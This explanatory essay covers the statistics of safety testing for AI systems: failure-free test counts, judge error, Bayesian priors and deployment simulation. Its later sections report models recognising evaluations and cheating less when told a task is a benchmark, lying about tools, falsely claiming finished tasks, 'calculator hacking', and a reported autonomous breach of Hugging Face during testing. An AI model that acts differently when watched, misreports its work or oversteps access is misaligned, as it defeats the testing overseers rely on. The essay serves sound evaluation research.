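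| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 145 million | 99% |

The engineering assistant is in the last row. A million tests give almost no protection over a billion projects, because an assistant that fails once in 145 million projects would almost certainly pass every test and then fail at least once over the billion projects.

When uses are much fewer than tests, the worst-case probability is about 0.37r, where r is the ratio of uses to tests. Keeping it below 1 percent takes about 36 tests per use, or 36 billion tests for a billion projects. The rule of three would take 300 billion, because it requires 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a hundred billion. The worst-case formula requires fewer tests because it accounts for the fact that a system likely to fail in use would often have failed a test first.

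If only 1,000 of the billion projects are opportunities for great harm, about 36,000 tests of such opportunities are enough to keep the worst case below 1 percent, and a million tests would lower it to 0.037 percent. Agents can run 36,000 tests in a reasonable time. But each test has to be as likely to produce the harmful action as a real opportunity, and that will be hard to establish for situations that rarely or never come up outside a test.

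The worst-case figure applies before testing begins, to a developer who will release the system only if it passes. It isn't the probability that a system will fail once it has passed. That probability has no useful upper bound without some prior belief about p, because even a system that fails half the time could have passed by extreme luck.

A developer who patches each failure and keeps testing gets a weaker guarantee. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that testers find and fix faults one at a time, and that each remaining fault could have the worst possible failure rate. If testing lasts as long as the period of use, a program that began with one such fault has at most a 25 percent chance of failing in use, and a program that began with five has at most a 76 percent chance.

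### Near-duplicate tests

All these calculations count independent tests, but real test sets contain fewer independent tests than prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the similarity between prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45 percent of the prompts were nearly identical to another prompt. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11 percent counted as unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of mathematics problems.

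If a failure-free AdvBench run counted as only 57 independent tests, 11 percent of its 520 prompts, its upper bound would rise from 0.57 percent to 5.1 percent. That count is probably too low, since a model can refuse one wording of a request and comply with another. Kaur's correction for correlated prompts lets an assessor choose a count in between. If the engineering assistant's million tests came from 10,000 templates with 100 variations each, and results within a template had a correlation ρ of 0.1, they would count as about 92,000 independent tests. The upper bound would then be 33 harmful suggestions per million projects instead of three.

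Assessors can't estimate ρ, the correlation between failures, from a test record with no failures. They have to use the correlation measured for milder misbehaviour or assume a high value.

The same results can also give different bounds depending on what the tester counts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, checked whether an evaluator reported a signal where there was none, and found no such false alarms. The upper bound on the false alarm rate is 13.9 percent if the tester counts 20 separate components, and 5.4 percent if the tester counts 54 combinations of component and test condition. The paper based its safety claim on the 20 components, the more cautious choice, and had set its tolerance of 20 percent in advance.

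Repeated attempts at a single task cause similar trouble. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against reading developers' published counts of tasks and attempts as independent trials. If a model tries ten dangerous tasks 30 times each and never completes one, the tester has 300 attempts but only ten tasks. Three hundred independent trials would give an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate, while ten would give 26 percent. The larger count is reasonable for a model that is equally likely to fail on every task, like the dice version of the assistant, but badly misleading for one that fails only on particular tasks. The paper also notes that a reported rate of 0 percent needs a denominator and a rounding rule, since four failures in 1,000 would round to 0 percent.

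### Judges that miss failures

Testers usually have another language model, the *judge*, read the outputs and flag harmful ones. If the judge misses a share s of failures at random, the developer needs 1/(1 − s) times as many tests with no flagged failures. Bishop and Bloomfield make the same adjustment, dividing the test time by the number of times a fault must cause a failure before somebody corrects it.

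The adjustment is often small. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had missed. These were about 13 percent of all the harmful responses, so a developer would need 15 percent more tests to compensate. The paper reports a lower false negative rate, 9.6 percent, because it divides by all 270 responses. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025) missed only three of 186 harmful responses, though it wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones.

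Misses matter far more when they aren't random. If the judge misses one kind of catastrophe every time, no number of tests will reveal that kind. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the judge models missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, by up to twenty to one. One judge's safety filter refused to assess some outputs, and it refused bad outputs disproportionately often. A tester who recorded those refusals as clean results would hide the very cases the judge was meant to find. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that score well in validation on ordinary outputs can become unreliable on outputs from adversarial attacks, whose text may be distorted and unlike anything the judges saw before.

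The assessor has to measure the judge's miss rate on the kind of failure the claim concerns. Real catastrophic outputs are scarce, so the assessor usually has to plant artificial ones. If the judge catches all 30 of 30 planted failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10 percent on its miss rate. That is good enough for the calculation as long as the real failures look like the planted ones.

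When the acceptable failure rate is very low, a judge's false alarms can greatly increase the number of tests needed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures a judge's errors on a small set that people have labelled, then adjusts the acceptable rate of flagged outputs to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the acceptable failure rate. TPR is the share of failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. This works well for common failures. But if the acceptable failure rate is one in a million, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless outputs, a perfectly safe system would have 1 percent of its outputs flagged, and a system failing at the acceptable rate would have 1.000089 percent flagged. Telling these apart would take more than 30 billion tests. If people reviewed every flagged output instead, 3.3 million tests with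 no confirmed failures would be enough, and about 33,000 outputs would need review.

### Stopping early and starting again

The sample-size table assumes that the developer chooses the number of tests in advance and accepts the result. Suppose a developer who needs a failure rate below one in 100 runs 299 tests and sees one failure, then runs another 174 and sees no more. The developer correctly calculates that one failure in 473 tests gives an upper bound just under 1 percent. Requiring no failures in 299 tests, or at most one in 473, would each pass a system with a failure rate of one in 100 at most 5 percent of the time. A developer who runs the extra 174 tests whenever the first 299 produce one failure would pass it 7.6 percent of the time.

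Starting again after each failure is worse, because even if the developer's fixes do nothing, a system with a failure rate of one in 100 has a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten runs of 299 tests.

One remedy is to treat testing as betting. A tester starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that the failure rate is at least one in 100. If the claim is true, the tester can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore stop whenever the total reaches $20 and reject the claim with 95 percent confidence.

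Someone who bets everything on the system never failing multiplies the money by 1/0.99 with each clean test and reaches $20 after 299 tests, as in the table, but loses it all if the system fails once. A tester who bets on a failure rate of one in 1,000 needs about 330 clean tests, but keeps a tenth of the money after a failure and can win back the rest with roughly 250 more clean tests. The extra testing seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of being allowed to stop at any time.

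No method of this kind can pass a system with fewer clean tests than the table requires. A rule that accepted 200 clean tests would pass a system with a failure rate of one in 100 about 13 percent of the time. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a sequential test that needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Such savings must be relative to fixed plans that are longer than the minimum, for example because they tolerate a few failures. The savings would be smaller for catastrophic choices, where plans usually tolerate no failures.

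Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as something to prove. The tester names a threshold rate and concludes that the capability is absent only after rejecting the hypothesis that the true rate is at or above that threshold. They applied this method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

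A developer testing for many capabilities at once can correct for the number of capabilities. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by that number. With ten capabilities, the permitted error for each falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which requires 77 percent more failure-free tests per capability. The correction is appropriate if the developer announces the absence of each capability separately. A developer who will release the model only if the tests for all ten capabilities are failure-free doesn't need it, because a model with even one capability at the threshold would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the tests for that capability.

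### Audits that look for weak spots

Good testers change their plans when they notice something suspicious. This helps them find failures, but their results no longer estimate an average failure rate, because they deliberately chose difficult cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses betting to work out what such an audit can establish.

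The audit tests two hypotheses at once. The first is that the model performs acceptably on every sufficiently common type of input. The auditor bets against this hypothesis, choosing the next type of input after seeing each result, and can reject it as soon as the winnings are large enough. The second hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a weak spot within a budget of m observations. The model passes the audit if this second hypothesis is rejected.

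An auditor who finds a weak spot can stop immediately. But Zhou and colleagues prove that, before the budget runs out, no valid procedure can pass a sound model more often than its permitted error rate. An adaptive auditor who hasn't found a weak spot so far might still find one with the next few choices.

In simulations with deliberately weakened models, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed it and passed the flawed model. These passes were mathematically correct because the hypothesis concerned only what that particular auditor would find. A pass shows that a model is sound in general only if the auditor would find any existing weak spot, given a large enough budget.

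Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the category labels.

The experiments looked for weak spots that covered at least 5 percent of inputs. The trigger version of the engineering assistant has a weak spot that covers one project in a million, which is 50,000 times rarer. An auditor with a good idea of where to look might still find it quickly, but one without would have to sample about three million projects at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

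## Adding prior knowledge to a failure-free record

The engineering assistant needs 300 billion failure-free tests, but its developer can run only a million. Developers also know how they built a system, how similar systems have behaved and what inspections have found. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors have argued for decades about how far such knowledge can make up for missing tests.

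### One failure in a billion hours

American aviation rules say that a failure that would prevent an airliner from landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, turns this rule into a number. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten subsystems, and each subsystem could fail catastrophically in ten ways, the probability of each of these hundred failures must be no more than about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per hour. Even at this limit, the fleet would have a 63 percent chance of at least one catastrophe over its lifetime.

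In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such figures by running the software. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of a billion hours to appear, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years. For a target of 10^-9 per hour, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure.

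Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow testing of more than ten copies, whereas an AI developer can run thousands. They also found that testing is feasible for a system that acts rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. An AI system that has one dangerous opportunity a day is closer to this case than to an autopilot.

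Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. With such tests, confidence depends more on whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

### Debugging and backup versions

A *reliability-growth model* uses the failures recorded while programmers debug a program to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between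 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Debugging slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In a command and control system described in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

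Fixing one fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) report in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that the British nuclear industry for this reason treated any changed program as a new one and required its reliability to be proved from scratch. A developer who retrains a model to remove one failure has the same problem, since the training may have changed other behaviour too.

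Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. As with backup AI systems, this helps much less if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

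A vote among three versions still improved reliability by a factor of five to nine, according to a later analysis of the same experiment cited in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 500 at the experiment's average failure rate.

Testing can't easily show that failures are independent. Suppose two versions of a system each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure.

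### Predicting the next billion uses

Bayesian statistics offers a direct way to combine test results with other knowledge. An assessor begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing beliefs about p before testing. To apply Bayes' rule, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each value of p by the probability that a system with that value would produce the observed results, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

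Littlewood and Strigini apply a flat prior, which gives every failure rate the same weight, to a program that has run for some time without failing. The chance that the program will run for the same length of time again without failing is then only one half. An assessor who starts with this prior must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving the program an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

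A similar formula applies to separate trials. Suppose every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. The probability of n clean trials is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability of n + k clean trials is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of k more clean trials after n clean ones:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

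When k equals n, this probability is just over one half. For the engineering assistant, n is a million and k is a billion, so the probability of a billion uses without a catastrophe is 0.1 percent.

That figure is a poor forecast because a uniform prior is far from neutral. Before any testing, it assumes a 99 percent chance that the assistant makes a harmful suggestion in more than one project in a hundred. Someone who knows only that p is small might instead consider each power of ten equally likely, so that p is as likely to lie between 10^-7 and 10^-6 as between 10^-3 and 10^-2. The answer then depends heavily on where the range of possible values stops. The next table shows the result of a million clean tests under five priors.

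| Belief before testing | Chance of a billion uses without a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.1% |
| All powers of ten from 10^-9 to 1 equally likely | 3.5% |
| All powers of ten from 10^-12 to 1 equally likely | 48% |
| 50% chance that p is zero, otherwise p = 10^-8 | 50.25% |
| 50% chance that p is zero, otherwise all values equally likely | 99.9999% |

The same test record can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on the prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when testing produces few or no failures, convenient assumptions about the prior can lead to dangerously unsound reasoning.

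The last two rows both start with a 50 percent chance that the assistant can never make a harmful suggestion. If a flawed assistant's failure rate p could be anything from 0 to 1, it would almost certainly have failed at least one of a million tests, so passing them all cuts the probability that the assistant is flawed to about one in a million. But if a flawed assistant has a failure rate of 10^-8, it passes all the tests 99 percent of the time, and a clean record raises the probability that p is zero only from 50 to 50.25 percent.

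Littlewood and Strigini show how much an assessor has to assume before testing. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor concludes that it has an even chance of running for another million. In one of their examples, the assessor must have given the program a 46 percent chance of surviving a million hours before seeing any tests, so most of the confidence came from the prior assumption.

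### Working from partial beliefs

*Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support, such as a 90 percent probability that p is below one in 10,000. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the question being asked.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with an expert's claim about a single system. If the expert is 99 percent sure that p, the system's probability of failure per use, is at most one in 10,000, the worst prior assigns the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as 1.01 percent, and nearly all of that comes from the expert's 1 percent doubt.

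After a clean test record, a system that always fails is no longer the worst case, because it would have failed the first test. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask the assessor for only one number, the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q. After n clean trials, the probability of k more is

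[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + k)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n],

and the method chooses the q that makes this as small as possible. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case, that q is neither very high nor very low.

If the future use is as long as the testing, the worst-case chance of success is 83 percent when P is 50 percent and 97 percent when P is 90 percent. Both improve on the 50 percent from the flat prior. But the formula helps little with the engineering assistant, whose use will be a thousand times longer than its testing. If P is 50 percent, a million clean tests guarantee only a 50.2 percent chance of a billion uses without a catastrophe. The failure rate that produces this worst case is about one in 130 million, close to the 10^-8 in the table. To guarantee a 99 percent chance, the assessor would have to be almost 99 percent sure before testing that the assistant had no dangerous faults.

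Strigini and Povyakalo also explain why an assumption that seems pessimistic can make the answer too optimistic. If an assessor assumes that any flawed system fails every time, a single clean test proves that the system is perfect. The prior in the last row of the table has a milder form of this problem, because it assigns flawed systems such high failure rates that a clean record rules out nearly all of them.

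*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to beliefs about several ranges of p. With a full uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials are enough for a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will also be clean. If the assessor assumes less, stating only the probabilities that a uniform prior would give to three ranges, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 clean trials, depending on the ranges. If the assessor states only the probability that p is zero, one failure reduces the worst-case chance of future success to zero, and no number of later clean trials can raise it.

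Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence between trials can change the results considerably. Poor records can also change them. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they consider a car's safety monitor whose log counts errors without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms, and find that assessors who try to use such data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

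Daniels and Tudor object to this kind of statistics more generally, because software often doesn't have a constant failure rate. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without an error and fail the next day. Hilton's model that changes its behaviour in 2032 is an AI example of the same problem. This is a good objection to treating hours of operation as independent trials. An assessor can still use probability to express uncertainty about whether a program contains such a fault, but more hours of the same kind won't resolve that uncertainty.

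### The probability of perfection

Strigini and Povyakalo's P is a *probability of perfection*, the probability that a system will never fail in its intended use. Rushby credits Littlewood with the idea. It has the advantage of not shrinking as exposure grows. If the assistant has a 99 percent chance of being perfect, it has at least a 99 percent chance of completing a billion or a trillion projects without failing.

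Estimating the probability that a program has no serious faults also suits the evidence that engineers collect. The American guidelines for aircraft software set 65 objectives for the second-strictest level and 66 for the strictest. Rushby asks how the extra testing at the strictest level could cut the failure rate from 10^-7 to 10^-9 per hour. It is easier to believe that careful inspection makes a program more likely to have no serious faults.

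Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considers three kinds of evidence for perfection: clean tests, the quality of the development process, and formal proof. Process evidence supports high confidence only after many successes. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent. To reach 99 percent, an AI developer would need 98 earlier models, all similar to the new one and all known to be free of catastrophic choices.

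Formal proof is stronger, but it applies to a mathematical description of the program, and that description may be wrong. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such a record, it is hard to say how likely a proved property is to be true.

It is also hard to justify a large prior probability that p is exactly zero for a language model. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that prompts that looked safe after a few samples often produced failures when models answered them many times. Some failures occurred even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. These were ordinary safety failures, so they don't prove that every model could make a catastrophic choice.

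Zhao and others therefore also use *quasi-perfection*, meaning that p is below some tiny value. For the engineering assistant, that value would have to be about 10^-11. The developer would need a reason to believe the rate is that low, independent of the million tests, such as an understanding of the mechanism inside the model.

The idea seems much more promising for a simple safeguard around the model. Rushby expects that software with a useful probability of perfection will be small and simple, and mostly monitor or back up something more complex. Suppose a short program blocks every command that could delete a company's main database, and an assessor is 99.9 percent sure the program is perfect. The chance that the AI system ever deletes the database is then at most 0.1 percent, however many decisions it makes and whatever its own failure rate. No feasible number of tests on the model could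 support that claim. However, the safeguard protects only against actions its designers anticipated, and Rushby says wrong requirements seem to be the main source of failures in safety-critical systems.

### Why driverless cars could gather the miles

The same arithmetic applies to road testing. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, starts from a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

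*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that conservative Bayesian inference might reduce the required mileage to a feasible level if the assessor already has fairly high confidence in the car. Commercial service has since supplied the miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, passed 100 million miles without a human driver in 2025 and had reached nearly 200 million by early 2026.

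A fleet can gather this much experience safely because it can start small. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes how this works for aircraft. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the whole fleet might make 100 million or more over its life. The test flights can't justify confidence in the fleet's whole life, but they may justify it for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

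Strigini and Povyakalo's formula shows why it helps to extend operation in small steps. If the prior probability that the system is perfect is 90 percent, the next stage has at least a 97 percent chance of passing without a failure when it is as long as all previous experience. If the stage is only a tenth as long, the chance is at least 99.6 percent.

Cars have other advantages. A fatal crash usually kills a few people at most, and the operator can then stop the fleet and look for the cause. Human drivers provide a standard for comparison. Less serious accidents also give early warning, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's method, only about four million miles without an injury would be needed to show that driverless cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

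If p stays the same, though, a billion uses have the same chance of at least one failure whether deployment happens all at once or in a hundred stages. Stages help only by letting people stop after the first failure. If the engineering assistant worked on a thousand real projects, then a million, then a billion, its developer would learn that a stage was too dangerous only after the catastrophe. Evidence about catastrophic choices therefore has to come from settings where the model can attempt the harmful action but can't do real damage.

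## Making tests resemble deployment

A test setting where a model can't do real damage necessarily differs from the setting where it will work. The bounds so far don't account for such differences. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a system fails in situations like the tests. This bound applies to deployment only under the *representativeness assumption*, which is that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet.

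A tester can relax the assumption if the mismatch is small. Suppose no kind of situation is more than c times as common in deployment as in the tests. If the system behaves the same way in both, its failure rate in deployment is at most c times its failure rate in the tests. With c = 10, the engineering assistant's million clean tests give an upper bound of 30 harmful suggestions per million projects instead of three.

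This doesn't work for situations that the tests leave out. If one real project in 10,000 is of a kind that no test contains, the assistant could fail on every such project, and the upper bound rises from about 3 per million to about 103 per million. More tests of the same kinds would reduce only the original 3 per million.

### Selected prompts and changing use

Developers often test models with prompts written for the purpose, or with real prompts selected for being difficult or dangerous. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares results on this set with real use of OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. The model produced disallowed violent content on 16.9 percent of the selected prompts but in only about 14 of every 100,000 responses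 to users, a rate more than 1,000 times lower. The set underestimated extremist content, which none of four models produced on the selected prompts but GPT-5.4 produced about five times per 100,000 responses in real use.

The way people use a model also changes. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those weeks, so changes in use weren't the only cause. Whatever the cause, a sample from one month may not represent the next.

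### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfect copy of real requests can give a misleading result if the model can tell that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

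A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so researchers also look for remarks about testing in models' written reasoning. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported a rise in test awareness from 1–2 percent in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 percent in an experimental model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models showed almost no test awareness until 2026, when they nearly caught up with American models within a few months. But the rate depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5 percent of the time in every condition.

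Models don't always write down that they have noticed a test, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, so the company also examines models' internal activity. In November it reported that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether test awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. An assessor needs that information more than the 43 percent figure.

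Experiments disagree on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Hobbhahn also reports that models misbehave covertly more often when researchers remove their awareness of being tested. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment on open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had little effect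 on the answers.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. When agents faced warnings, restrictions and obstacles, all six models studied did worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured changed the results substantially, and naming a false purpose shifted the results the other way. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

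For catastrophic choices, an assessor should still consider the worst case, in which the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises. If it recognises a share d of m tests, only m(1 − d) count, and the upper bound becomes 3/[m(1 − d)]. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs on several groups of standard tests, and it classified between 98.9 and 100 percent of each group as tests. At 98.9 percent, a million clean tests count as 11,000, which raises the upper bound from 3 to about 273 failures per million. At 100 percent, the tests provide no upper bound. This calculation is pessimistic, because a test is easier to recognise from the full record than partway through, and because the model may not change its behaviour when it recognises a test. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading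 model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* tries to solve these problems by testing a new model on conversations that users had with an older one. The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next response.

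An automated audit searches the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model then checks each response for every known kind, following fixed instructions. The share of responses it flags is the forecast rate for real use. After release, the developer runs the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

Replayed conversations look much less like tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as tests. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 remarked on being tested for alignment in 0.018 percent of real conversations, and the rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that. In two groups of alignment tests, it did so in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs.

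This comparison was easier than a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own old conversations, whereas a new model has to continue another model's. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original model's writing style affects whether other models classify a conversation as a test, and that the effect remained after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. A new model might therefore detect that it didn't write the earlier replies.

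### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine included lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

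The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered a forecast on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered a new forecast on 20 April. The team didn't make this final forecast entirely before release, but nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April.

The next table gives five of the 20 results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

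| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across the models, the median forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI acknowledges that some errors were roughly ten times larger. GPT-5.4's worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low.

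The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with seven (54 percent) for Challenging Prompts. This overstates the difference a little, because three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model. Across all tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84 percent of such changes correctly.

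It also estimated GPT-5.4's rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. The average advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results.

A simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was slightly more accurate on average than the simulation, even though the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Those large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows in advance which categories they will affect.

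To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mostly from technical differences between the simulation and ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues say they have since fixed the suspected main cause. Without the technical differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This remaining error comes from changes in what users do, and those changes could be larger for a model with very different abilities.

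### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

*Calculator hacking* means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. The result is encouraging because nobody had to write a test for the behaviour. But it is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it.

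The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new kind more common than about one in 35,000, assuming that the audit detects any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A kind at that limit would still occur about 29,000 times in a billion responses.

### Simulating tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on what its tools return. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that OpenAI's models had autonomously breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

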